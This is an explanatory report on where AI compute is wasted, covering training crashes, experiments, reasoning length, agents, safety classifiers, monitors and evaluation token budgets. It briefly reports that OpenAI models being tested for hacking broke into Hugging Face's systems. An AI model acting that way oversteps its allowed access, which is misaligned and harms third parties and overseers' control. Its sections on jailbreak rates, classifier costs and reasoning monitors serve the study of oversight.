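Llama 3's training run stopped most often, but it also used the most chips, and each chip was less likely to cause a stop than in the other runs. The teams counted slightly different events, so the comparison is rough.

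The number of crashes doesn't reveal how much work they destroyed. Teams regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume, and a crash destroys only the work since the last one. Frequent saving takes time, while infrequent saving puts more work at risk. A standard formula gives the share of time lost:

share lost = δ ÷ T + T ÷ 2M

Here δ is the time a save takes, T is the time between saves and M is the average time between failures. The second term assumes that a crash comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when T = √(2δM).

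In Solar Open's main training phase, the team saved a checkpoint every 133.5 minutes, and each save took about 18 seconds. With 56.2 hours between failures, this schedule lost 2.2% of training time, nearly all of it to crashes. Saving about every 45 minutes would have minimized the loss, lowering it to about 1.3%.

Restarting jobs took more time than the lost training had. The 23 crashes lost an average of 0.98 hours of training each. Getting a job running again took a median of 1.9 hours when software retried automatically and 3.3 hours when people restarted it, according to Lablup.

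Reflection measured both kinds of loss together. *Beam Model Technical Report* defines "goodput" as the share of a run's elapsed time spent on training steps that the final model kept. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) uses a similar ratio of productive time to elapsed time. Beam's goodput was 77% over 21.9 days, a loss of about five days, but Reflection was using the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those five days. Excluding that time, goodput was about 83% and the loss was about 490,000 chip-hours. Reflection relaunched the job for the last fifth of the run with better fault detection, a different saving schedule and other fixes, and goodput rose to 92.3%. Reflection could have avoided much of the earlier loss by having those fixes from the start.

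Goodput doesn't account for training that runs slowly. After a restart, Beam's training took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed, and 19 times it crashed again before it had fully recovered. This slow running lowers utilisation, which averaged 18%. Multiplying the 83% goodput by the 18% utilisation shows that roughly 15% of the arithmetic the chips could theoretically have done while assigned to the model was used to train it.

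Most of the other 85% isn't recoverable, because no known method comes near the theoretical peak. But Reflection's engineers found one avoidable loss. A routine that rescales numbers inside the model occupied so much of each chip that it delayed communication with other chips, and replacing it cut the time per step by 10%. A utilisation figure alone would not have identified this loss. Uneven division of work is another common cause of waste. Lablup cites a study in which slow workers delayed 42.5% of training jobs and wasted 10.4% of all chip-hours, mostly for reasons other than faulty hardware.

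Some idle machines are needed as spares when others fail. Reflection gave its main run 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and used the rest for low-priority jobs that it could interrupt when a machine failed. The Solar Open cluster had only 3 spare machines out of 63, and operators often used these up by keeping suspect machines out of training, which left too few replacements for automatic retries. A developer that leaves no machines idle may lose more hours to crashes than it gains from the extra machines.

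### Avoidable repetition

Two jobs repeat each other if they run the same code on the same data with the same settings. An auditor could search for such pairs with the job labels that Dean and Larsen propose. Some repeats are deliberate. Two runs that differ only in their random starting numbers end with slightly different scores, and a team has to know how large that difference is before it trusts a small improvement. At Reflection, a change had to be worth more than 5% of compute to stand out from this noise. A repeat is usually waste if the person who started it didn't know that a colleague had already done the run.

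Training data contains repetition too. Reflection started with 111 trillion tokens of web text and cut this to 52.7 trillion by removing near-copies of pages. Without that step, a model could spend much of its training on repeats of whichever pages people had copied most. Reflection then repeated data on purpose because good material is scarce. Beam trained on its text 1.73 times on average and on its code 2.32 times. In the team's tests, training on better web pages more often, rather than on all the selected pages equally, gave about the same benefit as 10% more compute. Repeating data is therefore wasteful only if fresh text of similar quality is available or the repeats teach the model little.

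Searches for good settings also produce many runs that a team discards. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that 1,472 of the 3,534 runs behind Moshi failed because of bugs, mistaken configurations or poor settings. The team cancelled most of them quickly and only four used more than a chip-year, so 42% of the runs took 10% of the compute. Eighty ablation runs took about as much compute, mostly after the team had trained the final model. Shrinking a few large ablations could save as much as preventing hundreds of small failures. López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest doing most ablations on smaller models or with far fewer training steps.

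Early stopping reduces the compute a search uses by ending runs that are doing badly. Suppose a team wants to compare 16 settings and each full run takes 1,000 chip-hours, or 16,000 in total. If the team stops the worst eight after 250 chip-hours each and the next four after 500, and lets the last four finish, the search takes 8,000 chip-hours. The team may stop the best setting if it starts slowly. Letting a few weak starters finish would show how often that happens, but would use some of the compute saved. The team also has to test the runs along the way, which is part of the reason validation and evaluation took 10% of Moshi's compute.

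### Predicting a large run from small ones

Teams can save more by never running most comparisons at full size. Reflection tested each proposed change on a "ladder" of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) before applying it to Beam, which has 23.4 billion. For the existing recipe, the team fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its training compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better:

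L(C) = aCᵇ + c

C is the training compute and L is the loss. The constants a, b and c come from fitting the curve to the small runs. Since b is negative, loss falls as compute grows, but it never falls below c.

To judge a change to the recipe, the team trained models with it and measured their loss. They then used the formula in reverse to calculate how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss, and divided that by the compute they had actually used. A result of 1.2 means the old recipe would have needed 20% more compute. A result of 0.8 means it would have needed 20% less, so the new recipe wastes a fifth of its compute by comparison. This test of waste is more direct than most, but its result holds only for the kind of text on which the team measured the loss.

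Testing changes on smaller models can save a lot of compute. Reflection's ladder increases training tokens in proportion to the number of active parameters, so compute grows with the square of that number. A 1-billion-parameter test takes about 1/550 of the compute of the full run. If a team tested a change at 1, 3 and 6 billion parameters (sizes chosen here for illustration), the three runs would take about 8% of the full run's compute, so the team could test a dozen changes with the compute of one full run.

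Reflection used the same approach to set Beam's learning rate without running a search on the full-size model. It started with a formula that relates the best learning rate to model size, amount of data and batch size, took some of the exponents from published work, and fitted the others to searches on small models.

One of Reflection's experiments shows that results from small models may not hold for larger ones. The team had sorted its English web text into 20 quality levels and wanted to know how many to keep. Keeping fewer levels means better text but more repetition. The smallest models did best with the top three levels, and the largest test models did best with the top six. Beam would be much larger than any of them, so the team kept nine, which was partly a guess because it had no test at that scale. If the team had tested only the smallest size, it would probably have discarded far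 too much text.

Errors that come from testing at too small a scale are harder to notice. The team learned little from models with fewer than 500 million active parameters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that some improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, help large models more than small ones. A small test may therefore reject a change that would have helped at full size. Small tests can also miss problems with the machines, such as a storage bottleneck in the Solar Open cluster that appeared with 60 machines but not with two to four.

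Beam's final loss matched the prediction from the ladder, which is good evidence that the method can forecast the loss of a recipe built from tested changes. It is weaker evidence about the changes that failed on the ladder, because a team that never tries them at full size can't find out which ones it wrongly rejected.

### Diminishing returns

The same formula shows how much a larger run would lower the loss. In an invented example, b is −0.15, c is 1.70 and the first run reaches a loss of 2.00, which is 0.30 above the minimum. Doubling compute multiplies that gap by 2 to the power −0.15, or about 0.90, leaving a gap of 0.27 and a loss of 1.97. A second doubling adds twice as much compute as the first but lowers the loss slightly less, to about 1.94. Halving the original gap would take about 100 times the compute of the first run.

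For the invented developer, the first doubling would use another 10 million H100-hours, at a cost of $20 million. The formula can't be used to determine whether a 0.03 reduction in loss is worth that much money. A small fall in loss might make the model noticeably better at a task that customers pay for, or make no difference they can detect. Reflection reports that Beam's scores kept rising during reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau, but a score can keep rising while each further point takes more compute than the last.

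A developer could sometimes have reached the same loss with less compute by choosing a different model size. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a team with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the compute-optimal balance, which gives the lowest loss for a given budget, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Olmo's larger model trained on about 170 tokens per parameter and Beam on about 1,000 per active parameter. By that standard, both models are too small for their training budgets, although the rule doesn't transfer directly to Beam, which activates only some of its parameters at a time.

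The balance doesn't account for compute used after training. Every answer to a customer takes compute roughly in proportion to the model's size, so a smaller model saves some each time. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a developer that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) to train a model and 100 to run it. As a rule of thumb, using ten times as much compute for training can cut inference compute to a tenth at the same quality. The developer could then use 10 zettaFLOP for each, reducing the total from 101 to 20.

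That rule covers several techniques. The estimates cited there for training a smaller model on more data are less favorable, with at most about 16 times the training compute exchanged for a fivefold cut in inference compute. In the same example, the developer would use about 16 zettaFLOP for training and 20 for inference, and the total of 36 is still far below 101. But if few people used the model and inference would otherwise have taken only 1 zettaFLOP, the same choice would raise the total from 2 to about 16. Whether the extra training is waste therefore depends on how many people use the model, which the developer has to guess beforehand.

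The invented developer uses 10 million hours for final training and 45 million for serving customers. Assume its models are at the compute-optimal balance, an hour does equal work in both uses, and the exchange rate for smaller models stays constant. Its total would be lowest with about 18 million hours of training and 32 million of serving, which would save 5 million hours. Under the rule of thumb, it would use about 21 million for each and save nearly 13 million. In either case, someone who looked only at the training row would think the developer had become much more wasteful.

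### Similar models from different developers

AI companies may use much of their compute to answer questions that another company has already answered. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's operational supply between them at the end of 2025. Each still had hundreds of thousands of H100 equivalents or more, and they train broadly similar models. Outsiders can't measure how much the companies' work overlaps, because the companies keep most of their experiments secret.

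The compute saved by companies that follow the leaders gives some idea of how much waste there is in training and experiments. Followers can copy published or rumoured methods, hire people who know what works, or train on a leading model's output. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several rivals built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. It also concludes, from patchy evidence, that training on a stronger model's output can reduce the compute needed several-fold.

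Those savings don't mean a second developer can skip most of the work. Epoch AI doubts that copying and distillation together make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Models that learn from another model's output may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, and a follower probably still has to do its own reinforcement learning. The two Chinese companies that Denain and Wu studied could learn from the leaders, yet both spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. The leading companies also copy from smaller ones, whose published research they read.

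Sharing results directly would save some of this compute. Reflection didn't need to search for every exponent in its learning-rate formula because other researchers had published some of them, and it adapted Olmo 3's method for repeating good web pages. Sharing failed experiments would help other teams just as much.

However, a team that relies on shared work also inherits its mistakes. Reflection found a correctness problem in a widely used open-source routine when it moved to new chips. It also tested two public classifiers that many teams use to pick good web pages, and one did little better than chance on a small set of deliberately difficult pages. Reflection then built its own classifier. In small-scale tests on general web text, using it gave the same benefit as training with 1.35 times as much compute and the better public classifier. Had Reflection accepted the public tools without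 testing them, it would have avoided the experiments but trained a worse model. Repeating work is most useful when the second team uses its own data or code, because an exact copy of the first experiment can reproduce its errors.

Competition gives companies a reason to look for cheaper methods. Epoch AI suggests that developers with little compute take more risks on ideas that could save a lot of it, and it credits DeepSeek with several innovations that leading companies could also use. But a company that expects rivals to copy its results immediately has less reason to pay for experiments. A single shared project would avoid duplicate training runs, but it might explore fewer ideas, and customers would have no alternative if it raised prices.

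Security concerns can justify training a duplicate model, and they can also be a reason not to share. A government may pay for a national model because it doesn't want to depend on a foreign supplier that could withdraw access. Reflection presents Beam as an advance for Western open models and compares its performance with the Chinese model GLM-5.2's. The two may be duplicates for a buyer willing to use either, but not for one who won't use a Chinese model. Sharing weights or training methods would reduce duplication, but it could also give dangerous abilities to people who couldn't have developed them, and the developer can't undo the release. Sharing a list of failed learning rates carries much less risk. Developers could therefore save some compute by sharing routine experimental results, even if they kept their models secret.

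### The invented developer's 42 million hours

As before, the developer's 7 million idle or failed hours include 5 million idle and 2 million failed. Of the 35 million hours in the experiments row, assume that 5 million generated synthetic data for released models, none of it redundant. Assume also that 10 million went to searches for good settings, in which every run was completed, and 1 million to jobs identical to earlier ones. The other 19 million went to different experiments.

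The table gives a low and a high estimate of what the developer could have saved, in millions of H100-hours.

| Source of loss | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle machines | 0 | 3 | Low: all 5 million were needed as spares or for repairs. High: 2 million were. |
| Failed runs | 0.5 | 1.5 | Cheap tests before launch would have prevented a quarter or three-quarters of the loss. |
| Searches | 2 | 5 | Early stopping saves 20% or 50%. |
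| Identical jobs | 0.5 | 1 | Half were useful checks, or none were. |
| Crashes and slow restarts | 0.3 | 2.6 | Better recovery saves 0.9% or 9% of the experimental hours that remain. |
| Total | 3.3 | 13.1 | |

The low estimate for idle machines, 5% of this developer's fleet, is plausible because 3 of Solar Open's 63 machines were spares, which is about the same share. The low figure for crashes comes from Solar Open's better saving interval, and the high one from the improvement in Beam's goodput. The crash figures apply less well to experiments, which usually run on fewer chips and crash less often. The percentages for failed runs, searches and identical jobs are guesses.

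The developer could thus have saved between 8% and 31% of the 42 million hours, worth about $7 million to $26 million. The estimate leaves out faster software, because nobody has identified a better routine for this developer to use. It also leaves out results that rivals had already found but kept secret, and experiments that brought small gains, since judging those experiments would require a value for each gain.

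Searches account for more of both totals than any other row, but the 10 million hours attributed to them is an assumption, so the developer should check that figure first. If its researchers already stop bad runs early, most of the saving from searches disappears, and the high estimate falls to about 8.5 million hours. To find out, the developer would have to label search runs in its logs and record when and why someone stopped each one.

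## Judging the compute used in deployment

The logs for the invented developer's 45 million serving hours record how many tokens each request took, but not whether an answer that used less compute would have been as good, or whether anyone needed an answer at all. An engineer can test by experiment whether less compute would have been enough. An answer's value to the customer is harder to measure, and its value to everyone else is harder still.

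### Reasoning past the answer

Most current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token of reasoning takes about as much compute as a token of the answer, and a chain can run to thousands of tokens. One way to judge whether reasoning is worth its compute is to run the model with and without it on the same questions:

gain per token = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ tokens generated

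*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) uses a measure of this kind. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing models' efficiency, instead divides a model's total accuracy by the number of tokens it uses, so the score also includes questions that the model could have answered without reasoning.

Neither measure shows when reasoning stops helping. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for that point in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They gave questions in mathematics, science and programming to six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each chain of reasoning at many points, had the model answer 16 times from each cut, and recorded how often it was right. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked. By the end of the chain, accuracy was 9 percentage points below that peak.

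A developer couldn't save all of those tokens, because the researchers used the correct answers to locate each peak afterwards. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the later drop somewhat. A fixed limit on length wouldn't work well, because when the same model tried the same question twice, the share of reasoning after the peak differed by 20 percentage points on average.

Customers increasingly use agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a search engine or a code editor. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model read records of agents' work and mark any text that someone could delete without losing useful work. It marked about 18% of the output. To check these judgements, the researchers deleted restatements and padding from the reasoning of one model, Kimi K3, while it worked. On real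 software bugs, they deleted 41% of the reasoning and the model solved 89.5% of the tasks, compared with 89.0% when they deleted nothing. On tasks with many unfamiliar tools, they deleted 46% and success fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. Deleting all the reasoning lowered success to 73.0% on the software bugs and 56.0% on the tasks with unfamiliar tools.

This is good evidence that Kimi K3 didn't need much of what it wrote. Deleting the text doesn't yet save compute, because Kimi K3 had already written it, a second model had to read it, and Kimi K3 then had to write its next step again.

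Zeng and colleagues also ran Kimi K3 at four levels of reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort used 0.99 million more tokens across the test tasks and raised success from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from high to maximum used another 0.80 million with no measurable improvement, yet the judging model classified 66% of the reasoning at maximum effort as useful. Both findings can be right, because deleting sentences tests only whether the model needed them for the approach it took. Comparing effort levels tests whether it needed such a long approach, so a developer choosing a default setting should rely on that comparison.

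A comparison of deployment compute has to include every token the model generates. With reasoning turned off, Kimi K3 did slightly worse than at low effort and used 1.48 million more tokens, because it wrote far more in its replies and tool requests. A developer that counted only reasoning tokens would have wrongly thought that turning reasoning off saved compute.

### Large models on easy requests

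A developer can also save compute by sending easy requests to a smaller model. Software called a router chooses the model for each request. The usual test is to compare the compute used with the router to the compute used when the best single model handles every request, at equal accuracy.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with 13 leading models on ten sets of problems. The best router matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the strongest model in the group, at 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers never matched it at any cost. A commercial router from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, scored 24.7% below GPT-5, though it chose from a different set of models. Prices include profit margins, so the saving in compute could be larger or smaller than the saving in money.

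Routers fail mostly on questions that few models can answer. In a separate test with 20 small models, Li and colleagues found that two of the leading routers correctly answered less than a quarter of the questions that three or fewer of the models got right. A request can look easy and still need a particular model. If a wrong answer makes the customer ask again, the repeated request may use more compute than the router saved.

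Small models don't always use less compute, either. On OckBench's problems, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens and got 21.5% right. A much larger model from the same family, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token, averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. Compute is roughly proportional to tokens times active parameters, so the small model used over twice as much compute per question and about seven times as much per correct answer.

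### Repeated text and repeated actions

An agent usually resends its instructions and the whole history of the task to the model at every step. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) used models to find mistakes in records of other agents' work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 14.2 million tokens when it worked without an agent framework. In the Claude Code framework, it read 40.4 million and wrote 0.6 million. Chips process input much faster than they generate output, but at 67 tokens read for each one written, the input still matters to the total compute.

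Prompt caching avoids much of this repetition. The provider stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of agents whose makers set up caching wrongly, cached input can cost about a tenth of the standard price. Suppose an agent sends the same 10,000 tokens of instructions 30 times. With caching, the customer pays the equivalent of about 39,000 tokens instead of 300,000. But if the agent's maker puts the current time at the top of the prompt, the start of the prompt keeps changing and the provider has to process everything again.

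The share of input that comes from the cache is therefore a simple measure of this kind of waste. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested caching in 500 agent sessions with 10,000-token instructions, using four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Caching cut costs significantly for all four.

Agents can also get stuck repeating an action that gives them no new information. *DeLoop* (2026) compares runs with such loops to runs without them. For the small model Qwen3-8B, looping runs took 10.5 more actions and 11,000 more tokens on average, and 85% of them failed, compared with 68% of runs without loops. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% of looping runs failed, compared with 12% of the others. Hard tasks may cause both the loops and the failures, so breaking a loop won't necessarily make the run succeed.

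A developer could stop a run that shows signs of trouble. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) measured the share of tokens that agents used after software first warned of a problem such as a loop. In failed runs with a warning, this share averaged between 47% and 64%, depending on task difficulty. Stopping at the warning would have saved those tokens but, as with early stopping in a search for settings, it would also have ended any run that was going to recover.

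A few runs may account for most of the excess. Zeng and colleagues found that with one agent framework, about a tenth of the runs on the tasks with unfamiliar tools took 73% of the steps. They also found that some frameworks started software tasks in the wrong programming environment, so agents spent many steps on errors unrelated to the task. Correcting the setup once would prevent these errors in every later run.

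The most common waste in their records was harder to prevent. It came from detours, in which an agent tried something plausible that didn't help. Many detours weren't wasteful if we judge an agent's step as we would an experiment, by what was known at the time.

### What an answer is worth

An answer wastes compute if nobody benefits from it, even if the model produced it efficiently. To judge the benefit, developers usually look at whether customers pay, whether they come back and whether the model completes their tasks.

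When people spend their own money on each request, payment is fairly good evidence that the compute is useful to them. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, found that many users pay more for better models although cheap ones are available, presumably because they notice a difference.

However, the person using the model often isn't the one paying. Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*, describes rankings of employees by token use at Meta and Amazon. Some employees set AI agents to useless tasks to move up the rankings, and the companies soon dropped the rankings. According to Munis (2026), an employee built Meta's leaderboard independently, and it awarded titles such as "Token Legend". This work would have counted as valuable by all three measures, because the employees came back every day,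 their employers were willing to pay, and the agents may well have completed the tasks.

When an AI feature is free or bundled, how much people use it or pay for it is weak evidence of its value to them. A customer with a flat subscription pays nothing extra for one more request, so that request may be worth much less to them than the compute costs. A search engine that puts an AI summary above every set of results will record heavy use even if most people scroll past the summaries. But a student who can't afford a subscription may get more from a free chatbot than a company gets from an expensive one.

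Automated spam does well on every commercial measure because the sender pays, gets the requested messages, and returns for more. Meanwhile, thousands of recipients lose time or money.

A developer could learn more by giving a random group of customers a version that uses less compute and recording whether they repeat requests, correct mistakes or leave more often than other customers. This would measure what the extra compute adds, which counting requests can't do. But it wouldn't detect harm to anyone outside the experiment.

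Despite these problems, the case for relying on what buyers will pay is strong. Buyers know what an answer is for, and a price gives them a reason to request only the answers they need. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then limited employees to $1,500 of tokens a month, so each employee has to choose which requests to make. An official ranking a novelist's requests against an accountant's would have much less information than they do.

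A market price even partly reflects the value of the chips' other uses. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reports that an hour on one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost $4.08 in spring 2026, up 48% in two months. Anyone who pays that has outbid other users. But customers with free access or flat subscriptions don't pay this hourly price, and Anthropic dealt with the shortage partly by limiting use at busy times. The price also reflects only buyers' bids. The public would benefit from a test that reveals a dangerous ability, but it doesn't bid for chips to run one.

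The price buyers will pay is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing between two customers' harmless requests, but a poor one for choosing between a customer and a safety test, or for deciding whether to serve a spammer. A chip's alternative uses matter most when chips are scarce. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce them. If a chip would otherwise sit idle, serving a low-value request deprives others of little except electricity.

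### Safeguards that run alongside the service

Some serving compute goes to systems that check the model's work. Classifiers examine requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and monitors look for misbehaviour in an agent's actions and reasoning. These systems don't improve answers and sometimes block harmless ones, so their compute would seem entirely wasted if it were judged by customer satisfaction.

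Their compute overhead varies widely. Anthropic's first set of these classifiers added 23.7% to compute costs and cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safety training from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that adds about 1%. A very cheap first check reads signals that the model already produces as it works. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a more expensive classifier. The total is:

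overhead = cost of first check + share flagged × cost of full check

If, hypothetically, the first check adds 0.5% and flags 2% of exchanges for a full check that adds 25%, the total overhead is 1%. The replacement also worked better. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one serious weakness, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Most of the original overhead was therefore avoidable, but only after someone had invented the better design.

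OpenAI uses a similar sequence, in which small classifiers select what a reasoning model reviews. When it introduced its gpt-oss-safeguard models, OpenAI reported that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some product launches.

Monitoring agents can take more compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. The system covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which OpenAI's stronger models use tools. OpenAI expanded the coverage after models it was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its compute it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the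 total overhead. OpenAI attributes the overhead to internal research, and a compute account should list it there rather than under serving. The 1%, 16% and 20% are shares of different totals, so they don't show which safeguard is more efficient.

A safeguard can be worth its compute even if it hardly ever blocks anything. Suppose the invented developer's classifiers take 1% of its serving compute, which is 450,000 H100-hours or $900,000 a year. Suppose also that they stop one serious attempt at misuse a year, and that each such attempt would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected benefit is $10 million a year. If the classifiers stopped only one attempt in ten years, the benefit would be $1 million a year, still slightly more than the cost. Estimates of these risks can easily differ by more than a factor of ten, so the calculation won't settle every argument,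 but it shows why the number of blocked requests is a bad measure of value. Most of the harm would also fall on other people, so a developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on safeguards.

A classifier may block only a small share of requests because few people are attempting misuse, because attackers who know about it have gone elsewhere, or because it is missing attacks. Testers can check for missed attacks by sending some on purpose, as Anthropic's testers did. Checking only a sample of requests would save compute and would still let developers estimate how common misuse is. But it wouldn't prevent misuse, because a classifier that checks one request in a hundred lets through nearly every attack.

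Reasoning that a model doesn't need for its task may still help a monitor detect misbehaviour. In tests of this kind of monitoring, OpenAI found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it takes more compute. Zeng and colleagues measured how deleting reasoning affected the agent's success and next actions, but not how it affected a monitor. A developer should test its monitors on shortened reasoning before treating what was cut as waste.

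### The invented developer's 45 million hours

A 10% saving on serving would free 4.5 million H100-hours, worth $9 million. The developer's total safety allocation is 3 million H100-hours, so moving the saved hours to safety would raise it to 7.5 million, two and a half times its present size.

A saving of this size is plausible. The best router in Li and colleagues' test cut costs by about 30%. If routing cut compute by the same proportion, the developer would reach this saving by applying it to a third of its serving. Safeguards that use less compute might save even more. If classifiers with the old 23.7% overhead checked all of the developer's traffic, they would account for about 8.6 million of the 45 million hours. Replacing them with classifiers that add 1% would save about 8.3 million hours. Removing the classifiers altogether would then save less than half a million more.

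New safeguards could also use up much of the saving. Suppose customers' agents take 15 million of the serving hours. Monitoring all of them at an overhead of 20% would take another 3 million hours, as much as the entire safety line. The account would list these hours under serving, with the other safeguards, so the safety line alone would understate how much compute the developer uses to prevent harm.

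Compute hours saved in deployment don't automatically go to safety work. If each request takes 10% less compute, an 11% increase in requests uses up the saving. Between October 2025 and late March 2026, business use of OpenAI's models through its API rose from 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute, according to Hindustan Times. If the hypothetical developer's demand grew that fast, customers would use up the saved hours in about three weeks. Lower prices could speed this up. Rogelberg reports that token prices have fallen 90% since 2023 while companies' spending on AI has risen.

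Managers can also move the hours to other work. When OpenAI closed Sora, it wanted the compute partly for coding and business products. The invented developer could use its saved hours for capability research, which might give its safety team more to test. It could also rent out the spare chips, as The Information reports some developers doing. Each of these uses brings in revenue or improves the product, while a larger safety programme may do neither. The safety team would get the hours only if someone with authority over the chips assigned them, or if a rule such as a reserved share or a tax on inference changed the incentives. The team would also need enough researchers and planned experiments to use the hours well.

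## Working out how much compute a safety evaluation needs

A safety test justifies its compute only if the result could change what the developer does, so a team working out how much compute a test needs should start with the decision that depends on it. This is often whether to release a model and with which safeguards, but it can come earlier. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a developer also has to decide how much freedom to give a model inside the company.

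### What a better test is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause a loss of 1,000, in whatever unit the developer likes. Safeguards would prevent that loss entirely, but using them causes a loss of 20. If the developer can't test the model, it should use the safeguards, because releasing the model without them has an expected loss of 50 (5% of 1,000).

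With a perfect test, the developer pays for safeguards only if the model is dangerous, so the expected cost falls to 5% of 20, or 1. Suppose instead that the test misses a fifth of dangerous models but never raises a false alarm. The developer then has a 4% chance of catching a dangerous model and paying 20 for safeguards, and a 1% chance of missing one and losing 1,000. The expected cost is 0.8 + 10 = 10.8. Extra compute that made this test perfect would be worth up to 9.8. Repeating a perfect test would be worth nothing, because the developer already knows whether the model is dangerous.

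For a test that misses a share m of dangerous models:

expected cost = 0.05 × [(1 − m) × 20 + m × 1,000]

This reaches 20 when m is about 39%. A test with a higher miss rate is useless for this decision, because the developer should buy the safeguards even after a clean result. Using more compute to cut the miss rate from 60% to 40% would therefore be worth nothing, but cutting it from 40% to 20% would be worth 9.2. So a small increase in a test's budget can be a waste even when a large one would be worthwhile.

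Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a general version of this threshold. A clean result justifies release if:

P(clean result if dangerous) ÷ P(clean result if safe) ≤ 1 ÷ (L × O)

L is the extra loss from missing a dangerous model rather than protecting against it, divided by the loss from needless safeguards. O is the odds, before the test, that the model is dangerous. In the example, the two losses are 980 and 20, so L is 49. O is 5/95, which makes the right-hand side 0.39, as before. For a regulator who thinks the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, the right-hand side would be 0.01.

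The miss rate is usually the hardest of these numbers to find. Kaur suggests running the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and seeing how often the test catches it. According to Kaur, developers often build such models, but almost none publish the catch rate. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether a clean result came from a test that misses 20% of dangerous models or 60%.

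The other inputs are also guesses, and the answer depends on them. If the chance of danger were 1% instead of 5%, replacing the imperfect test with the perfect one would be worth about 2 instead of 9.8, so a developer that is confident in its models will see little reason to pay for better tests. A test can't be worth more than the cost of the safeguards it might let the developer skip, provided those safeguards remove the loss. If they cost less than the test, the developer should install them and save the compute. Real safeguards leave some risk, so the developer may also need the test to decide whether to release the model at all, which can make the test worth much more.

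*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026), a study of decisions based on models' predictions, compares the cost of gathering more evidence on uncertain cases with the cost of wrong decisions. For one property of materials, the extra evidence was worth gathering if each measurement cost less than 20.7% as much as a wrong decision. The limit was 1.18% for a set of toxicity data, so no fixed share of a project's budget would have been right for both.

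### How long to let a model try

Evaluators set a token budget, which limits how much text a model can read and write on one task. A model that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it would have finished with more, so a budget that is too low can make a capable model look harmless.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much the budget matters. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the main experiments, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds results on the length of tasks that models can finish.

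The researchers gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models up to 100 tasks from each of five tests, which covered software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model tried each task ten times, and in five of these runs it learned whether each answer it submitted was right. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the test. Models could summarise their earlier work when they ran short of memory and could submit new answers repeatedly. The institute also used earlier runs on hacking tasks, with budgets of 50 million and 100 million tokens.

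For every run, the researchers noted how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. They could then plot score against token budget from one set of long runs, without running the test again at each smaller budget.

On the institute's suite of short hacking tasks, models' success rose steadily with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

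AISI also estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models on hacking tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. These figures are approximate because they come from a curve fitted to many tasks, but a sevenfold difference is too large to ignore.

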